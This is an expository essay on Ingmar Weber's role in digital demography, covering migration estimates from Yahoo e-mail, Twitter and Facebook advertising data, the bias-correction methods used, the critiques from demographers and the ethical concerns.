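# Ingmar Weber's role in building digital demography

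## Who Ingmar Weber is and how he came to demography

Ingmar Weber, born in 1978, is a German computer scientist who holds a professorship for artificial intelligence at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. Demographers know him for estimating migration from data on e-mail accounts, social networks and the advertising systems of companies such as Facebook. This work is part of digital demography, also called digital and computational demography, which is the study of populations using data from online services and of how digital technology affects population change.

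Weber's share in building the field is hard to isolate because he did most of his early work in it jointly, above all with the Italian demographer Emilio Zagheni, now a director of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (MPIDR) in Rostock. Institutions usually credit Zagheni with developing the field. In 2016 the European Association for Population Studies gave its Trailblazer Award to Zagheni alone. Keilman (2016), in *Report of the jury for the 2016 Trailblazer Award for Demographic Analysis*, praised Zagheni's estimates of migration flows from social media and other internet data and mentioned no co-author. Yet Zagheni (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists six peer-reviewed papers using internet data through 2016, and Weber co-wrote five of them. All three nominees for the award were population researchers, so the result is weak evidence about who did what.

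Biographical notes need the same caution. The BBVA Foundation attributes the 2016 award to Zagheni's "pivotal role in developing the field", which is broader than anything the jury wrote. Weber's notes are usually narrower. SciCAR's *Ingmar Weber*, a speaker's biography from 2022, describes him as a pioneer of one data source, online advertising data, who worked closely with sociologists and demographers. Humboldt Foundation's *Ingmar Weber* makes the strongest claim, crediting him with groundbreaking work on migration and results that are "considered more reliable" than official statistics. But the same text appears in Humboldt Foundation's *Prof. Dr. Ingmar Weber* under the heading "Nominator's project description", so it was written by a sponsor to support a candidate. The claim about reliability is also odd, because the method needs official statistics to correct its errors.

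### The problem demographers faced

Demography rests on a piece of bookkeeping, the population equation. Weber and State (2017), in *Digital Demography*, a tutorial paper for computer scientists, write it as

ΔP = (B + I) − (D + O)

where ΔP is the change in a territory's population over some period, B and D are births and deaths, and I and O are the people who move in and out. Nobody can join or leave a population in any other way, so the equation holds exactly. The trouble lies in filling in the four terms.

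Most modern states count births and deaths fairly well because each happens once, at a known place, and usually produces a certificate. Migration is harder to define and record. Someone who goes from Lisbon to Paris for eight months of work counts as a migrant if the minimum stay is six months but as a visitor if it is twelve, and the Portuguese authorities may never learn of the departure. People who cross a border without permission have good reason to avoid being counted. Censuses include many people whom other records miss, but they usually take place only every five or ten years. Population registers, which keep an updated record of each resident, provide figures sooner, but many governments don't have them.

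Rich countries also lack reliable migration data. Until the end of 2020, citizens of the European Union could settle in the United Kingdom without registering, so the Office for National Statistics estimated their number from surveys. In August 2019 the office reclassified its migration estimates as experimental. Researchers at MPIDR in Rostock still call the empirical foundations of migration research "surprisingly weak" in *Measuring and Modeling Migration and Mobility*, and blame incomplete coverage, inconsistent definitions and late publication.

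One way round the gap is to solve the equation for the missing part:

I − O = ΔP − (B − D)

Demographers call this the residual method. Suppose that a country of ten million people grows by 60,000 between two censuses and registers 100,000 births and 90,000 deaths. Natural increase accounts for 10,000 of the growth, so net migration must be 50,000. This figure is easy to calculate, but it has two defects. It gives only the balance of arrivals and departures, so 60,000 arrivals and 10,000 departures produce the same result as 500,000 arrivals and 450,000 departures. Every counting error in the censuses also carries over into the migration figure. If the second census missed one resident in 200, the country actually grew by about 110,000 people and net migration was about 100,000, twice the estimate.

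The literature uses two kinds of migration figure. A migrant stock is the number of people from one country who live in another at a given time, such as the Italians resident in Germany on census day. A migration flow is the number who move from one place to another during a given period, such as the Italians who moved to Germany last year. A stock can stay level even when flows are large, if arrivals roughly equal departures.

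Digital trace data are the records that people leave by using online services. An engineer who checks her e-mail from Madrid every day until March, and from Berlin every day after that, has left her e-mail provider a record of her migration without filling in a form. Such records are useful to demographers, but the main danger is selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a dataset differ systematically from the population they are meant to represent. A researcher who asked passengers at a bus stop whether they owned a car would conclude that the town had very few cars, and asking more passengers would not help, because people with cars would still be missing.

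To find out how large the bias is, researchers need a ground truth, a trusted measurement against which they can check the online data. In demography this is usually a census or a large official survey. This is awkward for migration, because researchers started looking for other sources due to faults in those same official figures.

### From search engines to migration

Weber came to demography from mathematics and computer science. He read mathematics at Cambridge and took his doctorate at Saarland University in 2007, with a thesis on the index structures that let a search engine find matching documents quickly. According to the World Bank's *Ingmar Weber*, he did his doctoral work at the "Max-Planck Institute for Computer Science". That institute is separate from the demographic institute in Rostock, though both belong to the Max Planck Society, and their similar names can wrongly suggest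 that he had a connection with Rostock. After a postdoc in Lausanne, he worked at Yahoo Research in Barcelona from 2009 to 2012.

At Yahoo, Weber could study what people typed into a search engine and, more unusually, something about who they were. In *The demographics of web search*, Weber and Castillo (2010) combined the query log of a large American search engine with the birth year, gender and ZIP code from 28 million of its users' profiles, and with US census data on the population of each ZIP code. By matching on ZIP code, Weber and his co-author Carlos Castillo could label each query with, for example, the average income per head of the area it came from. They could then ask how searches from rich and poor areas differ, or whether men and women click on different results for the same query. Because the income figures are averages for an area, a poor student lodging in a wealthy suburb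 would count among the rich. Readers outside computer science noticed the paper almost at once. In July 2010 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced its abstract in a post also titled *The demographics of web search* (2010).

Weber and Castillo (2010) also compared the make-up of the search engine's users with official figures for the country and reported that the two agreed well. A follow-up with Alejandro Jaimes used the log of 2.3 million registered users to link who people were with what they searched for and how they searched. In *Research Paper*, Price (2011) shared the follow-up's abstract with librarians.

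This work used the census to help explain searches, so it was not demography in the proper sense. Studying migration would require the reverse, using a company's records to learn something about the population that the official sources did not contain. But Weber was already joining company data to official statistics and checking whether the users resembled the population, both of which the later work would need.

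Weber and State write in their acknowledgements that Zagheni "introduced Ingmar to the world of demographic research in 2011", in reaction to the web search paper, and that this line of research would not have happened without Zagheni's "initiative and guidance". Acknowledgements tend to be generous, and friends wrote these. But Weber weakens his own claim to priority by crediting Zagheni, so the acknowledgements are about the best evidence available on who started the collaboration.

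Zagheni had finished a doctorate in demography at Berkeley in 2010, on how the HIV/AIDS epidemic affected orphanhood and kinship in Zimbabwe, and had joined the MPIDR as a research scientist that August. He lists a short visit to Yahoo's laboratory in Barcelona in August 2011, and his first paper with Weber, which estimated migration rates from e-mail data, followed in 2012. Zagheni knew which quantities demographers wanted and could not get, while Weber worked at the company that held the records and knew how to handle them. Zagheni was first author, but the order of the names does not show how they divided the work on the paper.

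Weber's slides give both 2010 and 2011 as the start of the collaboration. The later year is better supported because it matches both the acknowledgement and the visit. The web search paper appeared in 2010, so the two men may have been in touch before the visit, or Weber may have confused the two events.

Bogdan State, a sociologist at Stanford who later joined Facebook's data science team, noticed the e-mail paper and wrote a follow-up with Weber and Zagheni that appeared in 2013. Looking back on the Yahoo work in MPIDR (2018), Zagheni called it "a startup phase for the field of digital demography" and spoke of a small interdisciplinary group that had "planted the seeds", though he did not name its members.

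### Weber's tie to the Rostock institute

The two men have written together for well over a decade, but their published careers show no period in which they shared an employer.

| Period | Weber | Zagheni |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Yahoo Research, Barcelona | MPIDR, Rostock (research scientist, August 2010 to July 2012) |
| 2012–2014 | Qatar Computing Research Institute, Doha | Queens College, City University of New York |
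| 2014–2018 | Qatar Computing Research Institute (research director from 2017) | University of Washington, Seattle |
| 2018–2022 | Qatar Computing Research Institute | MPIDR (director) |
| Since September 2022 | Saarland University, Saarbrücken | MPIDR (director) |

Sources differ slightly on when Zagheni became director. MPIDR announced on 4 February 2018 that he had taken over from the founding director, James Vaupel, and would work part time at first while he met his obligations in Seattle. Zagheni dates the directorship from September 2018, the month after his Washington post ended. The two dates are compatible if the later one marks the start of full-time work. In October 2018 the institute launched its Lab on Digital and Computational Demography under him, according to CSDE's *MPIDR Symposium on Digital Demography hosted by Emilio Zagheni* (2018). He now runs a department of the same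 name, with two laboratories.

Weber is a long-standing external collaborator of MPIDR. He has no post in its Rostock laboratory and did not found it. MPIDR's description of *Combining Digital Trace Data and Representative Surveys*, a project on migrant stocks and flows, lists him under "in Collaboration with" as one of eight outside partners at universities from Southampton to Toronto. The entry for a second MPIDR project, *Demographic Differential Uses of Social Media, Social Network Sites, and Crowdsourced Platforms*, lists him as one of seven.

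Ingmar Weber presents himself mainly as a researcher in societal computing rather than as a demographer. The *Research* page of his website gives this as his field, by which he means both using computational methods to understand society and using digital tools to improve it. *Ingmar Weber*, his entry in the members' directory of the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population (IUSSP), demography's international scholarly association, lists his field of study as "Computer Studies" and includes migration among his specialisms. When Saarland University announced his Humboldt professorship, an award worth up to five million euros over five years, it used migration as its example of his research. But the announcement, carried by idw, also noted that his most cited work was on the automated detection of hate speech.

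Weber's move to Saarbrücken put him and Zagheni in the same country for the first time since they began collaborating. His work there included setting up an Interdisciplinary Institute for Societal Computing, and Zagheni gave a keynote at its inauguration in September 2023. Zagheni lists 86 peer-reviewed articles up to July 2024, 22 of them with Weber. They had in fact written at least 23 together, because the list omits Weber's name from a 2017 Twitter study he co-wrote. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Combining Facebook and survey data improves estimates of migrant populations* summarises one of their newer papers, which combines Facebook data with a conventional survey to estimate migrants by age and sex, partly because surveys tend to miss younger migrants.

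## The case for using online data, and the objections to it

Survey statisticians normally guard against selection bias by drawing people at random, so that they know each person's chance of selection. The users of an e-mail service, however, sign up by choice. In *Demographic research with non-representative internet data*, Zagheni and Weber (2015) asked whether researchers can learn anything about a whole population from such users. They found no definite answer, but said that researchers can remove some of the bias if it is regular enough, using a method that depends on whether they have ground truth.

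### Calibration

Where official figures exist for some places or years, Zagheni and Weber recommend calibration, which means estimating how online data differ from ground truth where both exist, and using that to correct the online data elsewhere. In its simplest form the correction is a ratio. If a census counts y migrants in a place and the online data show x, the researcher computes

c = y / x

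and then multiplies the online count by c in places without a census.

In an invented example, a census finds 10,000 Portuguese migrants in the north of a country, where a social network labels 6,000 users Portuguese. The south has 3,000 such users and no recent census. Applying the north's ratio of migrants to users, about 1.67, gives an estimate of 5,000 Portuguese migrants in the south.

Now suppose that in the north all 4,000 migrants under 40 use the network, but only 2,000 of the 6,000 older ones do. The ratios of migrants to users are then 1 for the younger group and 3 for the older. If the same ratios hold in the south, where the users are 1,000 younger and 2,000 older migrants, the estimate becomes 1,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 3 = 7,000. The single ratio gave too low a figure because it ignored that the southern migrants are older. For this reason Zagheni, Weber and Gummadi (2017), in *Leveraging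 Facebook's Advertising Platform to Monitor Stocks of Migrants*, allowed the bias to differ by age and country of origin.

Even the finer estimate assumes that the northern ratios hold in the south. If older southerners used the network more than older northerners, so that their true ratio was 2, the south would have only 5,000 migrants. The finer estimate would then be 40 per cent too high and the crude one would be right by luck, but the researcher could not discover this from the southern data.

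### Difference in differences

Without ground truth a researcher has no ratio to work with. Here Zagheni and Weber give up on levels and look at relative trends, using difference in differences: comparing how much two groups change over time, so that a bias that stays constant in each group cancels out. For two countries A and B, observed in years 1 and 2, the quantity is

D = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

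Suppose, again with invented figures, that e-mail records show emigrants per 1,000 users rising from 20 to 26 in country A between one year and the next, and from 12 to 14 in country B. The true rates rise from 10 to 16 in A and from 9 to 11 in B. All four online figures are too high because e-mail users emigrate more than other people do, but D is 6 − 2 = 4 in both sets of figures.

If the bias stayed constant, the researcher could read A's increase of 6 from the e-mail records and would not need B. Comparing A with B corrects for drift that both countries share. For example, the e-mail service might catch on among older people, who seldom emigrate, and lower the second year's measured rate by 3 in each country. A would then appear to rise by 3 and B to fall by 1, but D would still be 4. If the older people joined only in A, D would be 1, and the researcher would conclude that the two countries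 had barely diverged.

The subtraction also removes only a bias that adds a fixed amount. If users emigrate at twice the true rate, every change doubles too, so the researcher has to compare percentage changes instead. Even a correct D may show someone evaluating a policy only that emigration grew faster from A than from B. It does not give the number of people who left either country, so it cannot supply any of the missing terms in the population equation.

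Zagheni and Weber admit that their assumptions that bias is regular across places, demographic groups and time might not always hold. They also leave bias that varies unpredictably, with no ground truth to keep recalibrating the model, "beyond the scope of this paper". Unfortunately, this is often when people most want the data. *New Migration Data* (2023), a book chapter on Weber's website, points out that a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the Russian invasion of Ukraine makes timely data urgent and can also cripple the usual ways of collecting them. People fleeing a war may also lose their phones or take up new apps, so the bias is likely to shift when nobody can measure it.

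### Explaining the distrust to computer scientists

In their tutorial paper, Weber and State explained to computer scientists why demographers distrust online data. The reasons include selection bias and measurement error. Measurement error occurs when a record is wrong about the person who left it, for example because a phone reports the wrong location or a user lies about her age. Weber and State note that location errors vary with income, because people with higher incomes own newer phones with better sensors.

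A very large dataset reduces the effect of measurement error but does not remove it, and estimates for small groups are affected most. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of them from Nepal, and its software wrongly labels one in 200 of the others as Nepali. The software will label about 6,000 users as Nepali, and five in six of them will be from somewhere else.

Weber and State consider selection bias even harder to overcome. Because the first users of an internet service tend to be a country's technological elite, Weber and State call it "dangerous" to treat a service's Indian users as representative of India. But they argue that this bias need not lead cautious demographers to reject nearly all digital data except sources such as satellite images, which cover almost everyone. They point to new methods for correcting bias and to the growth of the internet, which reached just under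 3.5 billion people, 47 per cent of the world's population, by mid-2016, up from just over a billion nine years earlier.

The growth of the internet is the weaker argument for using online data. A service can reach most of a country and still miss the old and the poor, and rapid growth keeps changing the mix of users, which makes it harder to assume a stable bias. Weber and State argue more convincingly for combining sources. Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu cases from web searches, made large errors, and they cite research suggesting that Google might have avoided them by adding the US government's flu data.

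### Advertising data for the United Nations

Weber, Kashyap and Zagheni (2018) applied the same reasoning to the Sustainable Development Goals, and reported results, in *Using Advertising Audience Estimates to Improve Global Development Statistics*. The United Nations set these goals in 2015 and monitors them with 232 indicators, but poor countries lack the data to calculate many of them. The paper proposed filling some of the gaps with audience estimates, which are the numbers of users matching chosen traits that an advertising platform reports before anyone buys an advertisement. For example, when the researchers asked Facebook how many German men lived in Geneva as expatriates, it returned 1,100.

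Their main example was the gap between women's and men's access to the internet. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, had recent figures for only 84 countries, including 2 of the 31 low-income countries. Facebook could supply counts of male and female users for far more countries. In October 2018 it reported 133 million male and 40 million female users in India, and equal numbers of each in Belgium. Weber and colleagues compared three models for predicting the ITU's ratio of women's to men's access. The offline inputs were measures such as national income, literacy and internet penetration.

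| Inputs to the model | Variation explained (adjusted R²) | Mean absolute error in the ratio | Countries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's gender ratio only | 69% | 0.033 | 152 |
| Facebook's ratio and offline measures | 79% | 0.029 | 127 |
| Offline measures only | 62% | 0.037 | 132 |

The combined model fits best but covers the fewest countries, because it needs every input. A model using only Facebook data covers 25 more countries and is slightly less accurate. However, only 13 of the 84 countries with ITU figures belonged to the two lower income groups, so the researchers had to fit their models mostly to richer countries and then apply them to poorer ones. Weber and colleagues report that Facebook's ratio seems to work best in less developed countries, but they had few poor countries on which to check this.

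The example also supports their most interesting claim about selection bias, that it does not always matter. The absence of women from Facebook causes errors when counting women, but it is useful evidence of how far women lack access to the internet.

This defence does not work for migration, because a migrant who stays off Facebook is missing from the data. The researchers argue instead that they use an audience estimate as one input to a model that predicts the official figure, not as a count of the population. The model can correct a bias that is the same everywhere or that varies with age, origin or anything else they have measured, but not a bias that the available data cannot explain.

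Weber and colleagues liken audience estimates to "a kind of real-time census", and Zagheni and colleagues call Facebook's data "a continually updated census", although a census tries to count everyone, not just Facebook's users. However, Weber and colleagues recommend that researchers use these data "in combination with, not in replacement of" existing sources. The newer study of British migrants that the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science summarised gives the same warning. One practical reason is that a government that replaced its census with Facebook's cheaper figures would lose the means of correcting them.

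### Objections from demographers

Kashyap (2021), in *Has demography witnessed a data revolution?*, observes that demographers have long worked with large datasets and with imperfect data collected for other purposes. Kashyap still concludes that digital traces have enriched the field, while also bringing ethical, technical and conceptual problems.

Cesare, Lee and colleagues (2018) discuss the problems in more detail in *Promises and Pitfalls of Using Digital Traces for Demographic Research*. Zagheni is one of the five authors, so the paper is partly an insider's defence of the field. They reply to the criticism that online data are unrepresentative by pointing out that telephone surveys increasingly miss people too, because fewer households have a landline. This is true, but it doesn't make online data more representative.

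Their stronger reply is poststratification, which means reweighting the people in a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. They cite a team that polled Xbox users about an election and, after reweighting, got results very close to those of representative polls.

Reweighting works only if the users in each group resemble the non-users in it. Cesare and colleagues give an example that shows how this can fail, although they used it to make a different point. About 33 per cent of American Facebook users in their data were college graduates, compared with 61 per cent on LinkedIn. They calculated that the different age mixes of the two sites explained about 1 per cent of the gap. The rest came from differences in education between users of the same age. Reweighting LinkedIn's users by age to match Facebook's would therefore barely reduce the gap.

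Another objection concerns how researchers choose their questions. Someone designing a survey on unemployment has to define it before asking anyone about it. With digital traces, the data come first, and the researcher can try one definition after another with little effort, which makes it easier to settle on a result that is due to chance. Cesare and colleagues treat this as a reason to start from theory. Weber and colleagues acknowledge a related fault, the "streetlight effect", in which researchers study what they have data on rather than what matters most.

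Breen and Feehan (2024), in *New Data Sources for Demographic Research*, a commentary that is broadly optimistic, sort the difficulties under four headings:

- **Provenance:** whether researchers understand how someone produced the data.
- **Usability:** whether they can obtain the data lawfully and ethically, and whether others can repeat the work.
- **Representativeness:** who is in the data and who is not.
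- **Inference:** how to get from the data to the quantity of interest, and how uncertain the result is.

Audience estimates are most open to criticism over their provenance, because Facebook does not publish how it decides that someone is an expatriate. Weber and colleagues reply that Facebook makes its money from advertising and so has every reason to label its users correctly. This is only partly reassuring, because a company selling cheap calls to Mexico wants to reach people who phone Mexico, and a census would not necessarily record those people as born there. Weber and colleagues add that a model can predict well from an input that nobody fully understands. This holds only until Facebook changes its procedure. Zagheni and colleagues concede that researchers may have to recalibrate their models regularly, and Breen and Feehan ask researchers to state what they do not know about the origin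 of their data and how that might affect the results.

Weber and colleagues have a better answer to the objection about usability. The richest digital data often require a partnership with a private company, but audience estimates were free and needed no personal contacts. Even so, Breen and Feehan argue for continued investment in censuses and surveys, because all the new sources depend on them.

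Officials have been more cautious about social media than about some other new sources. In *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility*, written for the European Commission, Bosco, Grubanov-Boskovic and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 articles and reports, and thanked Weber among others for a critical reading. They found that researchers had validated mobile phone records and satellite images more extensively than social media or search data, and judged that only some types of data might be ready to move beyond the exploratory stage. They found that studies using the new sources often departed from official definitions of migration, and suggested that this might be partly because computer scientists dominate this literature.

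Better coverage would not solve the problem of defining migration. *Analyzing the Effect of Time in Migration Measurement* describes a hypothetical dataset with everyone's exact location at every minute of the day. This dataset would have no selection bias, but researchers would still have to decide which movements count as migration.

### A critic who uses the method

The most thorough criticism comes from Darin, a demographer who has used a version of the method herself. In *Demographic figures at risk in the digital era* (2025), she describes using satellite images to estimate the population of parts of Burkina Faso that census-takers could not safely enter. She worked in an office thousands of kilometres away, and came to wonder whether she had damaged the relationship between the state and the citizens it counts.

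Darin's technical objection is that the biases in digital sources are "neither random nor stable". Only the instability weakens Zagheni and Weber's case. Calibration is possible because the bias is not random but varies with traits such as age or education. If the bias is unstable, though, a correction that worked last year may fail this year. Her list of causes includes duplicate accounts and people who stay in the data after leaving the country. Darin does not reject modelling, but wants statisticians to treat the population as an unknown quantity and estimate it from several flawed sources at once, which is close to what Weber and his co-authors recommend.

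Darin disagrees with Weber and colleagues about who should control the figures. They argue that free audience estimates "democratize data access". She sees population figures turning into private property, and reports that telephone companies which once shared data for humanitarian work now sell it. She also warns of "expert colonialism", in which foreign academics with better computers displace a country's own statisticians. In Papua New Guinea, an estimate based on satellite images was nearly twice the figure projected from the 2011 census and drew widespread criticism.

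Darin's remedy is public oversight, including a public library of demographic data. But national control also has dangers. One of her examples is Tanzania, where from 2015 to 2019 it was illegal to challenge official statistics. Under such a law, an estimate from abroad may be the only check on the government's figures.

### Refugees and discrimination

Zagheni and colleagues raised the most serious ethical objection themselves, at the end of their 2017 paper. A tool that can count Italians in Washington state could also show where refugees have suddenly arrived, which could endanger them in a war zone. The researchers also mention discrimination, citing an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that suggested advertisers could reach Facebook users who were looking for a house while excluding those with an affinity for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic groups.

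Platforms protect individuals by rounding the estimates and refusing to report very small audiences. According to Weber and colleagues, the minimum was between 100 and 1,000 users, depending on the company. The researchers could not rule out that a skilled attacker might infer one person's traits by running many overlapping queries. Earlier versions of Facebook's system had leaked personal information through "custom audiences", which advertisers create by supplying the names, e-mail addresses or phone numbers of particular people. Weber and colleagues say they never use this feature.

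A minimum audience size does not protect groups, though. Five thousand refugees in one town, for example, are well above any threshold. Weber and colleagues call group profiling "harder to address" and give the example of a map of users interested in "Jewish prayer" or "gay bar". They say they analyse only anonymous totals, but that assurance does not cover others who copy their method. In 2017 Zagheni and colleagues called for a broad discussion of research ethics but did not propose a particular safeguard.

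Researchers also cannot easily rely on consent. Cesare and colleagues point out that nobody can obtain it from millions of users, and that the usual rules do not require it for anonymous data. But anonymity can fail. One project collected the Facebook profiles of an entire university year group, and reviewers identified individual students.

Official records can be as dangerous as online data. Darin recalls that 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed between 1941 and 1945, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 24 per cent in France. He cites the historian Blom, who attributed part of the difference to the quality of the Dutch population registers. The Nazis had to occupy the country to use those registers, whereas in 2018 anyone with a Facebook account could look up an audience estimate.

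## The studies that tested online data against official statistics

Zagheni and Weber began testing migration estimates from online data against official figures in 2012, three years before they published their general argument for calibration.

### E-mails and log-ins

In *You are where you e-mail* (2012), Zagheni and Weber estimated migration rates from messages that 43 million Yahoo users sent between September 2009 and June 2011. For each message they had the date and the sender's IP address, which usually reveals the country. They also had the birth date and sex that users entered when opening their accounts. They treated the country from which a person sent most messages as that person's country of residence. Someone who wrote mainly from the United States until June 2010 and mainly from abroad over the next year counted as an emigrant.

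The uncorrected rates were too high because, in places where few people are online, internet users tend to be better educated and more mobile than other people. Zagheni and Weber therefore multiplied the estimate for each age group and sex by a correction factor that depended on how many people in the group used the internet. They used official migration rates from about a dozen countries for this correction, according to iRevolutions' *Using E-Mail Data to Estimate International Migration Rates* (2012), a blog post by a colleague of Weber's in Doha.

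The estimates followed roughly the same age pattern as official data, but official rates had helped to set the correction, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The most original result, a curve of emigration from the United States by age and sex, had no official counterpart because the country keeps no record of people who leave. In a press release, the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2012) announced that comparable data now existed for "almost every country of the world". Zagheni and Weber were more cautious in the paper, writing that selection bias made estimates for any single point in time uncertain, especially in developing countries. They put more trust in their comparison of the sexes, which showed women's mobility rising faster than men's.

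Their follow-up with Bogdan State in 2013 covered more than 100 million Yahoo users and used log-ins instead of messages. A migrant was anyone who spent at least 90 days in each of two countries within a year, and the user's profile showed which of the two was home. By this definition, 223,344 users were migrants, roughly 0.2 per cent of the total. The definition is much looser than that of the United Nations, which requires a stay of twelve months, so it also includes exchange students and seasonal workers.

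State, Weber and Zagheni reported that their estimated probabilities of moving between countries were consistent with census data. Their results also fitted what sociologists already knew. For example, people were nearly four times as likely to migrate to a country with a colonial tie to their own. But a dataset can reproduce such patterns and still give the wrong number of migrants. In the World Bank's *Measuring International Mobility Through Where People Log In to Commonly Used Websites*, the economist David McKenzie called the selected sample the study's most important limitation. He thought it was most severe for migration between developing countries, because the data included very few users in Africa.

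### Twitter

Anyone could download public tweets, so researchers could use them to study migration without a company's internal records. For *Inferring International and Internal Migration Patterns from Twitter Data* (2014), Zagheni, Garimella, Weber and colleagues collected tweets from about 500,000 users in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Each user had posted at least one tweet with map coordinates between May 2011 and April 2013. The researchers divided these two years into four-month periods and kept only the users with at least three such tweets in every period, which left about 15,000 people.

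A user's country of residence for a period was the one where they posted the most tweets, provided it had at least three times as many of their tweets as the next country. A user whose country changed from one period to the next counted as a migrant.

The researchers had no official figures for such recent months, so they used difference in differences, comparing each country's change with the OECD average. Emigration from Mexico fell relative to the average, while emigration from Spain, Greece and Ireland rose. The Mexican result agreed with estimates by the Pew Research Center, but Pew's figures covered 2005 to 2010, before any of the tweets used in the study were posted.

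The sample was also too small to give much confidence in the results. The comparison included countries with as few as 100 users, where one extra emigrant raises the rate by a percentage point. The researchers were trying to measure differences of about that size. Zagheni, Garimella and colleagues warned that chance might have affected the results, and described the work as a feasibility study.

### Facebook's "expats"

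Facebook had far more users, but it provided only audience estimates, which count monthly active users. The estimate for Italian "expats" aged 18 or over in the state of Washington, for example, was 3,800. Zagheni and colleagues collected thousands of these estimates for their 2017 study.

The study depended on the "expats" label, which Facebook applied to users from 52 countries or territories. Facebook said only that expats were people whose original country of residence differed from their current one. Zagheni and colleagues inferred from a paper by Facebook staff that the company based the label on the home town and current city in a user's profile and on where the user's friends lived. In May 2017 Facebook counted 202 million adult expats worldwide. The United Nations had estimated 244 million foreign-born migrants of all ages in 2015.

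Their main benchmark was the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. For each pairing of US state and country of origin with more than 1,000 Facebook expats, they compared the expats' share of Facebook users with the survey's share of residents born in that country. A straight line fitted to these pairs of shares explained about 94 per cent of the variation.

Facebook underestimated the size of most migrant groups. A good linear fit between its counts and the official ones doesn't rule out such errors, because the fit would have been perfect even if Facebook had counted exactly half of every group.

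The fit was looser across 96 countries. Facebook's figures explained about 60 per cent of the variation in the World Bank's figures on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios rather than absolute differences. A looser fit is to be expected, because Mexicans in Texas probably use Facebook much as Mexicans in California do, while habits differ more between countries.

Zagheni and colleagues then looked at age. For Mexicans in both California and Texas, Facebook matched or slightly exceeded the survey among people in their early twenties or younger, and fell short among older people. Because the pattern was similar in the two states, the error in one could help to correct the other. They estimated the errors for all states together with the regression

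log(ACS) = β₀ + β₁ log(FB) + origin + age + ε

Here ACS is the survey's count of people of a given sex and age group who were born in a given country and live in a given state, and FB is the count of Facebook expats in the same group. The regression adds a fixed amount for each country of origin and another for each age group, and ε is the remaining error.

Their appendix gives the coefficients, which make it possible to work an example. The arithmetic here is not theirs, and it assumes natural logarithms. Suppose that Facebook reports 1,000 expats from Mexico among the men aged 20 to 24 in some state. The constant is 1.374, β₁ is 0.744, and the amounts for Mexico and for this age group are 0.540 and −0.483:

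log(ACS) = 1.374 + 0.744 × log(1,000) + 0.540 − 0.483 ≈ 6.57

This implies about 710 people. For men aged 55 to 59, the age amount is +0.519 and the sum is 7.57, so the same Facebook count of 1,000 expats gives a corrected figure of about 1,940 people, 2.7 times as high.

Neither figure is precise. The regression's residual standard error was 0.813, so the survey's figure for such a group could easily be half or double the estimate. The regression also makes the same correction for men and women, even though Facebook overestimated older Filipino men and underestimated older Filipino women.

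To test the method, the researchers fitted it to 40 randomly chosen states, predicted the number of migrants from each country in the other ten, and repeated this 50 times. The fuller model's predictions were off by 37 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent for a simple model that ignored age and origin.

This is good evidence that part of the bias is regular, at least within the United States. But an average error of more than a third is large, and the researchers needed a good survey to reduce it even to that level. They expected combining Facebook with traditional data to help more in developing countries that lack such a survey, where nobody could fit the same correction.

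### Seventeen European countries

Spyratos, Vespe and colleagues (2018), in *Migration Data using Social Media*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried a correction that relied less on migration statistics. Weber and Zagheni were among the authors. The idea was to divide the number of expats by the share of such people who use Facebook or its sister services. Nobody knew that share for migrants, so the researchers estimated it from the people around them:

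corrected number = expats / (w × p_d + (1 − w) × p_o)

where p_d and p_o are the shares of people of the same age and sex who use the services in the destination and in the country of origin, and w is the weight of the destination. If 60 per cent use them in the destination, 20 per cent do so in the country of origin and w is one half, the estimated share is 40 per cent, and 300 expats become 750 migrants.

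The researchers chose the weights that best matched the distribution of migrants in figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. These weights were higher for men and young people, which the researchers took as a sign that these groups adopt the online habits of their new country more fully. They then compared the corrected numbers for February 2018 with Eurostat's for January 2017.

| Migrants aged 15–64 | Corrected Facebook estimate | Eurostat | Difference |
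|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Romania, 17 countries | 2,063,879 | 1,956,573 | +5% |
| Born in Morocco, 17 countries | 1,041,958 | 1,353,672 | −23% |
| Born in the Philippines, 17 countries | 560,417 | 233,805 | +140% |
| All origins studied, in Spain | 4,259,132 | 3,685,856 | +16% |
| All origins studied, in Bulgaria | 165,211 | 34,905 | +373% |
| All origins studied, in Estonia | 35,079 | 74,678 | −53% |

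The results would have been worse if Spyratos and colleagues had not first removed several obvious errors. Facebook counted only 10,000 Greek expats worldwide, against a UN estimate of 993,000. It also counted 443,500 Americans in Italy, where Eurostat had about 40,000, and 16,660 Indians in Romania, where Eurostat had 360. Researchers could spot these errors because official figures existed, and they might have published similar ones for a country without such figures.

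The report's main success was detecting the growth of Spain's Venezuelan population. Eurostat's latest figure was 178,724, and the Facebook estimate was 270,533. Newer Spanish statistics then gave 223,463, so the population had grown, but by less than the Facebook estimate implied. However, the same method put the number of Brazilians in Spain at 204,401, against 98,016 in Eurostat's data, and the newer Spanish figure was only 119,137. Someone with only the Facebook estimates and the old Eurostat figures could not have told which of the two apparent surges was real.

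Facebook soon made the study harder to repeat. When the researchers finished collecting data on 5 February 2018, Facebook reported audiences as small as 20 users. Three weeks later it raised the minimum to 1,000, which was too high for most of their combinations of age, sex, origin and destination.

The report better supports Weber's work with Masoomali Fatehkia and Ridhi Kashyap on the gap between women's and men's internet access. Spyratos and colleagues compared countries on the UN's Gender Development Index, which covers health, education and income. The gap between women's and men's Facebook use explained 67 per cent of the variation in the index, compared with 49 per cent for official figures on the gap in internet access.

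### Britain, where the survey was also in doubt

The European report used Eurostat figures as its benchmark, but Britain had no official figure that could serve as one. Its Labour Force Survey interviews about 41,000 households a quarter but leaves out student halls and anyone who has lived at an address for less than six months, so it misses many young migrants.

In *A Framework for Estimating Migrant Stocks Using Digital Traces and Survey Data* (2021), Rampazzo, Bijak and colleagues, again including Weber and Zagheni, therefore assumed that both sources were wrong. They estimated the number of migrants from 20 EU countries in the summers of 2018 and 2019 by combining the two sources in a Bayesian model, which starts from explicit assumptions and revises them using the data. The model treats each source's count as the true number of migrants distorted by that source's biases, and uses economic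 and demographic conditions to help predict the true number.

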